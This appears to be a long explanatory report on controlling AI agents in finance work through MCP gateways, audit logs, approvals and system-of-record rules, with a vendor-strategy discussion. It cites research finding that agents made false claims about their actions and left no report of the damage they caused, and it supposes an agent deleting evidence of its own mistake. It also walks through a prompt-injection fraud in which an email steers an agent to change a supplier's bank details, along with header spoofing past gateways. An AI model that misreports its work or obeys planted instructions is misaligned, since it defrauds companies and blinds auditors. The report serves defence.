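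A finance department should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions it can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts state whether the user could reverse the action. The department should also test whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which software blocks before they take effect. If a clerk approves a test payment of $42,000 for a $4,200 invoice, the department knows that its approval step isn't catching such errors.

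### What a company can undo

Accountants correct a wrong payment entry in the ledger by adding a compensating entry that cancels it, rather than deleting the original. If the agent recorded $4,200 against the wrong expense account, the accountant credits that account with $4,200 and debits the right one. The balances are then correct, and an auditor can still see both the mistake and the repair.

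A compensating entry corrects the company's own books but can't bring back money that has already left the bank.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's phone number | Cancel | Restore the old value from the record's history |
| Delete a customer record | Cancel | Restore it from a recycle bin or backup, if one still exists |
| Post an entry to the ledger | Cancel | Add a compensating entry |
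| Pay a supplier | Cancel the scheduled payment | Ask for the money back or deduct it from the next invoice |
| Email a customer | Cancel, if the email is still queued | Send a correction |

A company can make an irreversible action safer by delaying it. Because the clerk's agent schedules payments for a later date, someone has time to notice a duplicate and cancel it. Railway's 48-hour undo works the same way. A delay helps only if somebody checks the queue in the meantime, and it doesn't suit suppliers who need their money the same day.

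Reversal is also harder when the original write triggered others. Reopening an invoice doesn't recall the payment notice a workflow sent to the supplier, and restoring the whole database from last night's backup would erase everything staff entered this morning. To repair only the damage, the company needs a list of every change the agent's call caused.

### What the log has to record

The agent's own account can't serve as that list. Besides the false claims that Sadon and colleagues counted, Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the runs that caused damage, the agent left no usable report of it, usually because it ran out of steps first. The software that carries out the call has to keep the record. For one payment, it might contain:

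```json
{
  "trace_id": "7d3f0a92c41b4e6f8a5520be91c6d7e4",
  "person": "clerk-1187",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "task": "Pay S-2041's invoices due this week",
  "sources_read": ["email-90312", "PO-3307"],
  "tool": "schedule_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-2041", "invoice_id": "INV-881",
    "amount": 4200, "pay_on": "2026-12-11"
  },
  "request_key": "pay:INV-881:1",
  "approval": {
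    "by": "clerk-1187", "at": "2026-12-08T10:14:07Z",
    "shown": "Pay $4,200 to supplier S-2041 on December 11?"
  },
  "result": "committed",
  "change": {
    "payment_created": "P-5520",
    "invoice_status": {"before": "open", "after": "scheduled"}
  }
}
```

The `person` must come from the verified token, since a shared service account would hide who made the request. The `shown` field records what the clerk saw, which matters if the clerk later disputes having approved the payment. The values before and after the change let someone reverse it. OpenAI recommends a similar minimum record and advises companies to log references to sensitive material rather than copy all of it. The log should also include refused calls, so investigators can tell an attempt from a completed change.

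No single program has all this information. The host has the clerk's conversation, the MCP server has the tool call, and the finance system has the database change. A trace identifier links them. The host creates one when the clerk makes the request, and each program passes it on with its next call. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, it travels in the message's `_meta` field in a standard web format:

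```
traceparent: 00-7d3f0a92c41b4e6f8a5520be91c6d7e4-51c09ab27fe3d806-01
```

The first number is the format's version, and the last holds settings, such as whether the caller recorded this trace. The long number identifies the whole request and stays the same throughout. The shorter number after it identifies the step that sent this message, so each program replaces it with its own. According to Model Context Protocol, a monitoring tool can then display the host, the client, the server and the systems behind the server as one sequence.

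The trace reaches the ledger only if the finance system saves the trace identifier with payment P-5520. Many business products may have no field for it. In that case, the MCP server can log the identifier next to the payment number it received. An auditor who starts from a suspicious payment can then look up P-5520 in the server's log and use the identifier to find the clerk's request, the email the agent read and the approval.

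Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks, but an audit log has to keep every write for as long as the company's accounting rules require. A trace identifier doesn't prove who made a request, because any client can send any value. The log should be in a system that the agent's credentials don't let it change, because an agent cleaning up old records might otherwise delete the evidence of its own mistake.

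## Where a call can be checked and stopped

Because `schedule_payment` always pays the account in the supplier record, a fraudster who wants the money has to get the record changed first. Suppose the finance server also offers a tool called `update_bank_details`, and the clerk's role includes the right to use it. An email that seems to come from supplier S-2041 announces a change of bank and asks for INV-881 to be paid into the new account. The agent makes two calls:

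```
update_bank_details(supplier_id="S-2041", account="...7730")
schedule_payment(supplier_id="S-2041", invoice_id="INV-881",
                 amount=4200, pay_on="2026-12-11")
```

### Five chances to stop the payment

The host has the best evidence of why the agent is making these calls, because it holds the email and the clerk's original request, which didn't mention bank details. It could refuse any account number that came from an email, or ask the clerk to confirm the change. But it can't verify whether S-2041 has a new bank, and its rules cover only its own calls, so if the clerk also connects a second AI application to the finance server, that application follows its own rules.

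The identity provider acts earlier, when the client asks for access to the finance server. It can limit scopes as well as access, as Posta, Pathan and Kobler explain in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*. An administrator could allow only two people who maintain supplier records to have the scope for changing bank details, and the clerk's first call would then fail. But the identity provider never receives the calls themselves, so if the clerk needs that scope for honest changes, it can't stop the same token from being used for a dishonest one.

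A gateway sits between the agents and the MCP servers, so it receives both calls, with the clerk's verified identity and all the inputs. It could block `update_bank_details` for every agent and leave such changes to people using the finance system's screens. If it kept a history of calls, it could also block payments to any supplier whose account an agent had changed in the past five days. It would miss a change someone made on the screens, and it has no copy of the supplier's old account number.

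The MCP server can look up the old number before it acts. It might find that S-2041 has used one account for six years, and return a question that shows the clerk both numbers. But it doesn't have the email that prompted the change. The company could also check the new number with an outside service, but then it has to trust that service too. Microsoft (2026) describes an invoice agent that uses such a third-party server to validate bank details, as an example of how poisoned tool descriptions could be used to attack a finance team.

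The system of record has the supplier's full history. It could hold the new account number and all payments to S-2041 until a second employee approves the change. This is the strongest of the five checks against this fraud because it applies to every change, whether from an agent, a person or an overnight import. However, the second employee may see only a routine request in the clerk's name, with no sign that a stranger suggested it.

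### How a gateway handles a call

The client connects to a gateway as if it were an ordinary MCP server. The gateway collects the tool lists of the servers behind it and returns only the tools the user is allowed to use. When a call arrives, the gateway verifies the token, applies the company's policy, attaches the credential the server needs, forwards the call and logs the result.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a system that applies its rules twice, once when the agent lists tools and again when it calls one. The second check matters because a model can call a tool that was never in its list, by inventing the name or reading it in an email.

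*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that by default only approves or refuses a call and leaves other software to make it. The gateway sends a refusal as a protocol error so that the agent's program can't mistake it for a tool's result, and it ignores what the program reports about which user is active. This check helps only if the program follows the gateway's decision. In an optional mode, which is safer for payments, the gateway makes the call itself and retrieves the necessary credential only after approving the call.

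The way a gateway presents tools also affects security. *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven gateways and found that "hierarchical" ones resisted instructions planted through tools markedly better than "flattened" ones. The flattened gateways were faster and used fewer tokens when there were few tools, but their time and token use grew steadily as irrelevant tools were added.

Some MCP security products could not stop the bank-details call. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences sit, reports that the scanner MCP-Scan inspects settings and tool descriptions before anything runs, while the gateway MCP Guardian enforces permissions and approvals on live calls.

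### The tool's name in a header

Until July 2026, a search and a payment looked the same to most network equipment. Both were web requests to one address, with the tool's name inside the message body. The July revision requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into headers:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_bank_details
```

An ordinary firewall can now block a tool, or limit how often anyone calls it, without reading the request body. A server can also mark some of a tool's inputs for clients to copy into headers. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of allowing each customer ten `execute_sql` calls a minute, a rule that security teams wanted but could rarely enforce before.

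Payment details fit this scheme badly. Model Context Protocol permits clients to copy only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers, so an amount that the schema defines as a decimal number has to stay in the body. It also advises against copying sensitive data, which would include bank account numbers, because every intermediary can read and log a header.

If the headers could differ from the body, a caller could "show a gateway one request and the server another", according to Model Context Protocol's *StandardHeaderValidator*. For example, a client could put `search_invoices` in the header and `update_bank_details` in the body. The gateway would read the header and let the request through, and the server would run what was in the body. Servers must therefore compare the header with the body and reject any mismatch with status 400 and error code -32020.

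Older versions of MCP have no such rule. A client using the November 2025 version could put anything in these headers, and the server would not compare them with the body. A gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that give an older version number or none, or send them to a checkpoint that reads the body. The gateway also needs to decode headers before checking them. Headers can carry only basic characters, so a supplier name such as "Müller" is sent in encoded form, and a rule that looks for the plain name would miss it.

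The Model Context Protocol release announcement says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But the protocol's own rules forbid trusting inputs copied into headers when making security decisions, since a model may have taken them from a stranger's text. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* offers a sensible compromise, though Tigera has an interest because it sells a gateway. It suggests that a gateway can safely refuse a call on the header alone, but should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. For INV-881, the gateway needs the supplier and amount from the body and the clerk's identity from the verified token.

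### One gateway for a whole workforce

The production gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe takes over several jobs from individual MCP servers. It logs users in, stores and refreshes their tokens, records every call and puts dozens of servers behind one address. It also lets the model search for tools instead of giving it the full list. The servers only have to verify the gateway's tokens, using a shared code library. An employee installs one connector and can use every server that company policy allows.

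After an employee logs in, the gateway keeps the access token and gives the client a session string that stands for it. For older systems that accept only an API key, an administrator loads the key into the gateway in advance. Neither the token nor the key reaches the employee's laptop. But the gateway holds credentials for much of the company, which makes it the same kind of target as Drift and Klue.

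Kumar and colleagues divide authorization between the gateway, which decides whether a person may use a tool, and the system behind it, which decides which data that person may access. In the fraud example, the gateway would check whether the clerk may use `update_bank_details`, and the finance system would check whether the clerk may edit S-2041. The gateway therefore doesn't need a copy of the finance system's permissions for each record.

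A single query of the gateway's log showed a security review what every agent had done for every user in the past month. Kumar and colleagues report no measurements of delay or test attacks, and they don't describe what happens when the gateway fails. They write that checking whether a user is entitled to a service account "makes this flow safe". The check stops people who lack that right, but a clerk who has it would pass even if the clerk's agent had read a fraudulent email.

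### Secure MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding security checks to the protocol itself. Under Secure MCP, every user, agent, server and data source would register and receive a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. Two parties would verify each other before exchanging calls. Each call would carry a "security context" listing the people and agents who delegated the task, the risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy engine would permit the call, refuse it, or permit it with conditions such as hiding some of the data. A signed log entry would record the decision.

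The list of delegations would be useful in accounts payable, since the finance server would have both the clerk's name and the agent's. The risk level is less reliable because the agent supplies it in the request. One of the sample policies allows a sensitive operation if the risk is below medium and the list of delegations includes a verified human. A misled agent could label the bank-details change as low risk, and the clerk is a verified human, so the policy would allow the call. The design also gives each tool a sensitivity level, and a finance department would do better to base its rules on that.

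Hou and colleagues support the proposal with one worked example and a table that matches 26 risks to parts of the design. They conclude that it can effectively reduce the most pressing threats, but in February 2026 the reference implementation was still on their roadmap, and they had not measured its speed or tested it against attacks. The table's defense against prompt injection is policy checks that stop planted text from raising an agent's privileges, but the fraud against S-2041 needs no extra privileges. Many vendors would also have to join a common registry before it protected much.

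### Checking the query on its way to the database

Some MCP servers send SQL queries straight to a database, often through an account with far more privileges than the server needs. Ma and colleagues documented these excess privileges and built a system called MAP to contain them. MAP enforces "operational intent", their term for the kinds of operation a company assigned to a server when installing it. It doesn't examine the user's request.

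The company gives each server process a ceiling of READONLY, WRITE or ADMIN. MAP runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and checks each message that a process tries to send:

```
if the process has no ceiling:              allow
if the message isn't going to a database:   allow
if it's too short to hold a query:          allow
if MAP can't recognise it as a query:       allow

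class = READONLY for SELECT
        WRITE    for INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
        ADMIN    for CREATE, DROP, ALTER, TRUNCATE
        ADMIN    for any other first keyword

if class is above the process's ceiling:    deny
otherwise:                                  allow
```

The check runs outside the MCP server, so an attacker who takes over the server can't simply switch off the check. A blocked query never reaches the database, and the database still applies its own permissions to queries that MAP allows.

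MAP made the right decision for every combination of the three ceilings and eight SQL operations, and classified all 2,000 test queries correctly. The researchers got 123 of the 254 surveyed servers running, and the legitimate operations they tried on them still worked. In another test, on 31 servers with hard-coded database passwords, they tried to change data and delete a table through server processes with a READONLY ceiling, and MAP blocked every attempt. MAP added an average of 28 microseconds (4.4%) to each query, though the delay at the 99th percentile grew by about 40%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%.

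MAP's classification is crude because it checks only the first keyword. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one message, so by the published rules `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE invoices` would count as a read. The classifier's tests varied capital letters and leading spaces but didn't include multiple statements. MAP would also block a harmless report that begins with `WITH`, a common way to start a long query, unless the server had an ADMIN ceiling. MAP lets messages through unchecked if they are in a format it doesn't decode.

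MAP is also designed for an MCP server that runs on the same machine as the database, so customers of a vendor-hosted finance system cannot use it. It could not stop the fraud either, because changing a bank account and scheduling a payment are both writes. It would suit a server that only produces reports from the company's own database.

### Central gateway or system of record

A central gateway lets a company write a rule once and apply it to forty business products, including some that could not enforce it themselves. The company can also cut off a departing employee's access in one place. A gateway that handles both email and finance can link events that the finance system can't, such as when an agent reads an outsider's message and then immediately changes a supplier's account.

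A policy may not work the same way at every checkpoint. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested a single policy inside the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, on the network path and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In 1,865 comparisons, the other three checkpoints gave the same decisions as the one in the agent's code. But when a call contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more, the hook did not check it against the policy and, under the system's default settings, did not stop the call.

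Many rules were never applied. Of 1,540 test cases, 1,195 could not go through the MCP gateway, although Shaw attributes 878 of those to the way the test was set up. The study covers one system, which Shaw also built, so its numbers may not apply to other products. Companies using other products can still follow its advice to check that every rule can take effect at the checkpoint where they rely on it. A finance department, for example, could send a test change of bank details that the gateway should block.

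The delay a gateway adds is short compared with the model's response time, so it is a weak reason to avoid one. On one laptop, Shaw measured a median of 92 milliseconds for a decision made at the gateway and 40 milliseconds for one made in the agent's own code. *Prompts Don't Protect* puts a typical model response at between half a second and 30 seconds.

Rules that depend on earlier calls have a more serious drawback because they can block legitimate actions. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), two such policies stopped agents from copying sensitive data to forbidden places, but they also blocked an unrelated note that an agent tried to send after reading something sensitive. A gateway that blocked every payment after an agent had read an outsider's email would stop most of the clerk's work.

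If the gateway fails, the company has to stop every agent or let calls through unchecked. For payments, stopping them is the right choice, even on a busy day. Running several copies of the gateway makes an outage less likely, but a faulty rule would affect every copy. A gateway can also cause less obvious failures. Körbächer warns that if it removes a particular response header, the client can't learn which extra scope it needs. The clerk would then never get the chance to approve that scope. A gateway also can't check calls that go around it, such as those from an agent with a terminal and a stored API key. The finance server should therefore accept connections only from the gateway, and the company also has to restrict the finance system's API.

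The gateway's largest disadvantage is that it has little business context. It receives an amount of $4,200, but not the purchase order that shows whether that amount is correct. A company could copy approval limits and supplier data into the gateway, but it would then have to maintain two versions. If the finance director lowers the approval limit from $10,000 to $5,000 in the finance system, the gateway may keep using the old limit.

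Rules about money and official records belong in the system of record wherever it can enforce them, because there they apply to employees and older integrations as well as agents. The gateway is the better place to control which people and agents can reach which tools, and to keep a common log. If the finance system can't hold payments after a change of bank details, the company should put that rule in the MCP server if it controls the server, and otherwise in the gateway.

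### Payments that pass every check

Suppose the fraudster has taken over S-2041's real mailbox and replies in an existing conversation about INV-881. The host prompts the clerk, who recognises the sender and confirms. The token is valid, the gateway allows the tool, and the MCP server shows both account numbers. A second employee reads the email, verifies that it came from the supplier's address, and approves the change. Every check has worked, but the money goes to the fraudster. A phone call to a number the company already had on file might have prevented this.

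Even without an attack, an agent can also make a payment that is permitted but unwise. Suppose the goods on INV-881 arrived damaged and a colleague of the clerk is negotiating a refund by phone. The invoice matches the purchase order and the account is correct, so the payment goes out and the company loses its bargaining position. A "disputed" mark on the invoice would stop the payment, but only if the colleague remembers to set it.

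Limits on a call are also looser than what the person asked for. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, for at most $1,500, and the cheapest costs $847. No standard turns "cheapest" into an $847 limit that software can enforce, so a $1,400 ticket would pass a check against the $1,500 limit.

The same review observes that "Enforcement sees the call, not the workflow". None of the ten families of mechanism it examined offered more than partial control over the cumulative effect of an agent's permitted calls. For example, an accounts payable agent might pay sixty valid invoices on Thursday, each within the clerk's limit and to the right account, and leave too little in the bank for Friday's wages.

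## What remains of a business product without its screens

A clerk can now use an agent to pay a supplier without opening the finance system. How much the software vendor loses depends on what the customer was paying for besides the screens. A system of record has at least six layers, and an agent affects each differently.

| Layer | In the clerk's payment | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | The invoice form and the approval page | Replaces most data entry, but people need screens for review |
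| Data model | What a supplier, invoice and purchase order are, and how they link | Uses it |
| Business rules and workflows | The approval limit, and who gets the request next | Takes over some decisions, needs firmer enforcement of the rest |
| Permissions | The clerk may pay suppliers but not create them | Needs more of them, for agents as well as people |
| Committed transactions and their history | Payment P-5520 and the record of who approved it | Uses them, and needs more detail |
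| Links to outside parties | The bank, the auditor, the tax authority | Uses them |

The screens are the only part of a business product that an agent clearly replaces, and it also creates a need for new ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a person supervising a hundred coding agents has so much to keep track of that Microsoft had to build a new interface (Latent Space, *Satya Nadella*, 2026, transcript). A clerk whose agent has prepared sixty payments also has a lot to check, and a chat window is a poor place to do it.

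The data model is easy to undervalue because users never see it. It lets an agent look up which purchase order an invoice belongs to, whereas an agent with only a folder of PDFs might have to guess. Amble argues that agents will also need new kinds of record, such as tasks, policies and delegated authority, because existing data models describe deals and tickets for people to look at. That is probably right, but a company can add a table of agent tasks to its finance system without replacing the table of invoices.

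### Will the rules move to the agent?

Nadella made the strongest claim against business products on the BG2 podcast in December 2024. He called them "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic", according to the transcript in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?*. CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the basic operations on a stored record. He expected the logic to move from each product into agents that update many databases at once. Customers would then start replacing the databases too, since nothing valuable would tie them to a particular one.

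Microsoft would gain from this because it sells agents and the computing power to run them. It also sells Dynamics 365, which competes with Salesforce and SAP, and in the same answer Nadella mentioned how often Dynamics was winning customers. In *Apps Apocalypse*, Evans (2025) asks whether such talk is meant to stop companies buying from Microsoft's rivals. He was reporting on a May 2025 speech by Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, who also predicted that traditional applications would shrink to databases, but ones that feed ServiceNow's platform.

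Part of Nadella's claim already holds for the clerk's work. Neither the email product nor the finance system contains the instruction to find an emailed invoice, compare it with the purchase order and ask about any difference. A person used to follow that instruction, and now an agent does. An approval limit can't be kept only in the agent, because it must also apply to clerks working by hand and to overnight imports, which don't go through the agent.

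Nadella has since narrowed the claim. In the 2026 interview he saw no reason to reinvent the data models under existing products, saying "my general ledger better be a general ledger", and he wanted to keep much of the business logic. He gave the example of Power BI, Microsoft's reporting product, where someone who builds a sales dashboard has to define what counts as a sale. That definition is still useful to an agent that never displays the dashboard. He now argued that vendors had sold the data model, the rules and the screens as one package and would have to learn to sell them separately. Microsoft has an interest in this version too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he describes charging by usage when agents query the data beneath Microsoft 365.

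Microsoft's *From apps to agents* puts decision logic in a shared layer above the applications, but also relies on the applications to enforce business rules and permissions. Both can be true if the agent chooses which actions to attempt and the application allows or rejects them. In that case, the product keeps the rules that matter most for payments, and its database is much harder to replace than Nadella suggested in 2024.

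### The claim that the commit is what counts

The opposing view is that databases will stay at the centre. FlashDBA, a database blog, argues that everything is interface until the database commits a change, meaning that it stores the change permanently, and only then is there a record. In its example, a model may assess a borrower and a workflow may route the application, but the borrower has no credit to draw on until the bank's core system commits the new limit. The blog adds that the underlying systems survived the moves from green-screen terminals to web pages and then to phones. Silk, which republished the article, sells infrastructure software for databases and has an obvious interest in this view.

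The history is a good reason not to assume that a new interface destroys an old product. It is less useful for predicting the effect of agents because they, unlike web pages, can decide which invoice to pay.

FlashDBA also overstates what a commit does. A company that has received goods generally owes the supplier whether or not anyone has entered the invoice, and committing a fraudulent invoice doesn't create a genuine debt. The commit makes the company's systems treat something as true, so the system of record has great practical importance but also needs good rules about what to accept. FlashDBA draws the new arrangement as a user, an agent and a database, with no application between them, and lists the application's logic among the things AI can increasingly replace. Like a general query tool, this arrangement bypasses any approval limit that the application enforces.

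### Amble's middle position

Amble expects some of the value in the screens to move down to the data model, permissions, workflow rules and legal compliance, and the rest to move up to products that carry out work, produce data nobody else has, or connect several companies. Her employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in young software companies, which benefit if customers come to see the established products as replaceable.

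The downward half is better supported. Amble observes that habit kept customers loyal for years, and that sales managers even took Salesforce with them to new jobs. An agent has no such habits, but it still needs explicit rules, such as which German orders need two approvals, and many companies have written theirs down only as settings in the product. She estimates that AI makes it cheap to recreate the first 80% of a system of record, which is a useful start, but that a real replacement also needs the remaining 20%, including the exceptions and approvals. She gives no measurements, so the split is best read as a rough impression.

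The upward half rests more on prediction. Amble's clearest example of a company with a real-world operation is the delivery service DoorDash, and she acknowledges that it has not historically been a system of record. She also accepts that network effects, in which a product gets more useful as more companies join, have been weak in this kind of software. They may become stronger if buyers' and suppliers' agents settle invoices on one platform, but a finance department choosing software today can't count on that.

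### A customer system, a recruiting system and a ledger

The three positions look more or less convincing depending on the product. This comparison starts from Amble's, with some changes to her view of legal duties:

| | Customer system | Recruiting system | General ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal duties | Protecting personal data | Protecting personal data, treating applicants fairly | Keeping accounts that auditors can verify |
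| Who depends on it | Sales, billing, support | A small hiring team | Most departments, auditors, tax authorities |
| Use of old records | Constant | Occasional | Constant, since balances build on past entries |
| Replacing it | Hard | Painful but manageable | Hardest |

Nadella's original claim fits the recruiting system best. Its workflows are short, few other systems depend on it, and a hiring team could plausibly run an agent on top of a plain database. The employer will still need the system's records to show how it chose if a rejected applicant complains of discrimination. Amble overlooks this in describing the records as largely "write-once", on the grounds that nobody has much reason to look at them after a decision. Agents could also make old applications more useful, since an agent can search 40,000 of them for a new vacancy, which a recruiter would never try. The employer would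 then have more reason to keep the records in good order, though not necessarily in the same product.

The transaction-centred claim is weakest for the customer relationship management (CRM) system. A salesperson who marks a deal as 90% likely commits a change to the database, but the entry is an opinion that may change to 40% next week. Much of a CRM consists of such estimates and of notes about conversations. It is hard to replace because billing and support also use its data, and because it has accumulated years of discount and approval rules. Amble's downward layers describe this well. An agent with access to the emails and calls could rebuild many of the notes, perhaps more completely than the sales staff entered them.

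The transaction-centred claim is strongest for the ledger, but an auditor needs more than a committed entry. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a public company's controls over its financial reporting, those controls are meant to ensure that records reflect transactions accurately in reasonable detail and that the company spends money only as its management has authorised. Payment P-5520 meets the second aim only if someone can show that the right person approved it. The ledger's value therefore depends on the permissions and rules around it, and a company that copied the entries into a cheaper database would have to rebuild those permissions and rules as well.

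### What the screens enforced

Amble and FlashDBA both treat the screen as the part of the product most exposed to agents. They are right about its role in letting people see and enter data, but screens also control what people do. Amble notes that Salesforce's interface made sales staff enter information they would otherwise have left out and gave them a common vocabulary. A menu with six deal stages stops 200 salespeople from inventing their own. If the underlying field accepts any text, an agent bypassing the menu may write "nearly there" where the sales forecast requires "Negotiation".

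Screens also showed warnings and slowed people down. Someone typing an invoice sees the supplier's name and perhaps a notice that another invoice looks similar, and has time to stop before submitting it. Nobody designed the slowness as a safeguard, but a manager who reviews the day's entries relies on there being few enough to read.

SAP's check for duplicate invoices shows how such a control can disappear. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice by email and on paper. The clerk's agent records the emailed copy, and a scan of the paper copy arrives a week later. If the clerk types in the second copy, SAP can compare its supplier, currency and reference number with those already in the ledger. SAP refuses the duplicate if the check is switched on for that supplier and its message is set as an error.

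Now suppose the agent records the second copy through SAP's programming interface. SAP's support notice *BAPI/EDI/API* states that the system does not check for duplicates when invoices for purchased goods arrive this way. (A BAPI is an SAP function that other programs can call.) The ledger then holds two open invoices that both look valid. A request key built from SAP's document number would not connect them, because each copy gets a new number. The company may pay twice even though its duplicate check is on and the agent did only what it was allowed to do.

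The company can close this gap if it knows the gap exists. A support specialist at SAP explains that the customer must install a particular correction and then change two messages, which are off by default, into errors. Making them warnings is less effective because, according to SAP's *BAPI warning and information messages*, warnings do not appear when a program creates the invoice through the standard function. In the public cloud edition, the duplicate message for an invoice entered on the screen is only a warning, so the control depends on a clerk reading it. SAP doesn't let customers make that message an error without a change to the standard product.

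Other vendors document the same kind of difference:

| Product | Applies on the screen | Also applies to calls from other software |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Field marked as required on the page layout | Field required in its own definition, or a validation rule |
| ServiceNow | UI policy | Data policy |
| Oracle NetSuite | Warning that waits for the user to respond | Setting that treats warnings as errors |
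| SAP, purchase invoices | Standard duplicate check | Extra correction, with two messages set as errors |

Administrators can easily choose the wrong setting because both look the same on screen. O'Leary notes in *Making a Salesforce Field Required* that users see the same red asterisk whether the requirement is set on the page or on the field, but only a field-level requirement stops an integration from leaving the field blank. The stricter settings also have exceptions. ServiceNow's *Data policy* says these policies cover its main programming interface by default, but administrators can exempt imports and an older type of web service.

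NetSuite can warn a program about a problem after saving the record, when it is too late to cancel. Oracle's *SOAP Web Services Warnings, Errors, and Faults* gives the example of a program that adds a customer without a postal code. NetSuite saves the customer, reports success and returns a warning that includes the words "Click Cancel to edit the address". An agent might understand the warning and correct the record afterwards, which most older integrations would not do. NetSuite also has a stricter setting that would have rejected the record.

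Screens can also hide data without protecting it. If an administrator removes the salary field from a Salesforce page, a recruiter's agent could still read the salary through the API and put it in a summary for a candidate. To prevent this, the administrator has to withdraw the recruiter's permission to read the field. Salesforce's tutorial *Try It Out* warns that page layouts control only the pages for viewing and editing a record, and should never be the only restriction on sensitive data.

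These gaps are older than agents. Companies have sent SAP invoices electronically for decades, and an engineer who built such a connection could discover a missing check during testing and add it. With an agent, a clerk who has always used the screens may switch to the API in an afternoon without anyone thinking of it as a new integration. Changing the interface therefore changes security, even if the clerk's permissions stay the same. Before connecting an agent, a company should list the rules its screens enforce and try to break each one through the API on a test system.

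Working through a browser is slower and more expensive for an agent. Its advantage is that the agent sees the same required fields and error messages as the clerk, although it can still click past a warning.

### Rules in code and rules a model follows

Once a company has found its rules, it has to decide where to put them. One of Amble's examples is that discounts for strategically important customers can skip the finance department's review, but only at the end of a quarter. In code, with an invented threshold, the rule might be:

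```
if discount > 0.20 and not (customer.strategic and quarter_end):
    require_approval("finance")
```

The alternative is to write the same rule as a sentence in an agent's instructions and let the model apply it. The sentence is quicker to change, and the model can handle cases the programmer didn't foresee. For example, it could use the account's history to classify a small customer as strategic because it belongs to a large group. Microsoft also expects companies to save effort by writing a policy once for agents that work across many applications. But the model's flexibility also lets a salesperson influence the result by writing enthusiastic notes about the customer.

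Code gives the same answer every time for the same inputs. COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations whose internal control framework is widely used, describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). It advises companies to treat the outputs as claims that need checking, and notes that a model's performance can shift when the data changes or the vendor releases an update. Prompts therefore need the same change control as other system settings. A company that lets any sales manager edit the agent's instructions is in effect letting any of them change the discount policy.

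The difference matters most when the company has to prove that it followed a rule. AS 2201 lets an auditor rely on last year's test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed and the company keeps good control over its programs and who can alter them. But checking that nobody has changed a language model would not show that it applies the rule correctly to the next invoice, which may be worded in a way the model has not processed before.

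An auditor could test the model on a sample, as auditors do with checks that people perform. Small samples prove little about rare errors, though. If the model breaks the rule in 5% of cases and errors are independent, the chance that it passes 60 tests in a row is:

```
0.95^60 ≈ 0.046
```

Sixty clean results are enough to make an error rate of 5% or more unlikely. The auditor would need about 3,000 to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and would have to start again after a significant change to the model or its instructions. The auditor can't rely on a year without a known mistake instead, because AS 2201 requires testing a control directly and doesn't allow inferring that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

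Like models, people don always decide the same case the same way, yet companies have always relied on their judgement for some decisions. A model that applied a vague discount policy more consistently than twelve sales managers would be an improvement, and the company could test it far more often than it could test them. But when the company already knows the exact condition, as with a payment limit or a tax rule, using a model adds uncertainty and almost no benefit.

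Code can also give the wrong result if the data it depends on is wrong. If salespeople can tick the `strategic` field for any customer, the software will approve every discount, even though it is applying the rule above correctly. A model could help without replacing the rule by reading the account history, proposing a value for the field and giving its reasons. A finance manager could confirm the proposal before the code used it. An auditor would then test the code once and check a sample of customers to see whether they deserved the label.

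## How vendors and customers have responded

If agents replace only the screens, customers would probably keep their systems of record but open them less often. Vendors that charge per seat (one licence per employee) would then have to charge for what agents do. If agents change the products themselves, customers would probably switch to other systems, or keep the old one as a cheap database and move their business rules elsewhere.

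| | Only the screens change | The products change |
|---|---|---|
| Human logins | Fall | Fall |
| Contracts with the vendor | Continue | End or shrink |
| Spending | Moves from seats to metered use | Moves to other vendors or in-house software |
| Rules and data | Stay in the product | Move elsewhere |

Contracts, and where a company keeps its rules, are better evidence of which view is right than a fall in logins, which both views predict.

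### Headless 360

Salesforce committed most clearly to the first view in April 2026, when it launched Headless 360. The company says that with Headless 360, software can use every capability of its platform through an API, an MCP tool or a typed command. According to VentureBeat, the launch included more than 60 MCP tools and more than 30 sets of instructions for coding agents. Much of it was for developers, who could now use an agent such as Claude Code to build and manage a company's Salesforce setup.

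Salesforce (2026) announced an extension on August 19 that is closer to everyday office work. One new MCP server, still in open beta, lets an agent look up a customer's own record types, workflows and validation rules as it works, so a developer doesn't have to list them in advance. Another server offers nearly 200 operations on Data 360, Salesforce's product for combining customer data. Agents could previously do little more than query that data, but they can now also create audience segments and start marketing campaigns.

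According to Salesforce's product page, agents that connect this way inherit a customer's existing permissions, field-level security and sharing rules. The design is sound, but it doesn't cover rules that exist only in the user interface, and it didn't prevent the Agentforce leaks.

Critics doubt that much of this is new. Amble writes that the APIs "have largely existed for years" and calls the announcement a classic Salesforce marketing launch. Barry, in *Salesforce's Headless 360*, also points out that Salesforce has always had APIs, but thinks the product has really changed because the screen is no longer at its centre. Salesforce's August announcement traces the idea to a web API the company introduced more than 27 years ago.

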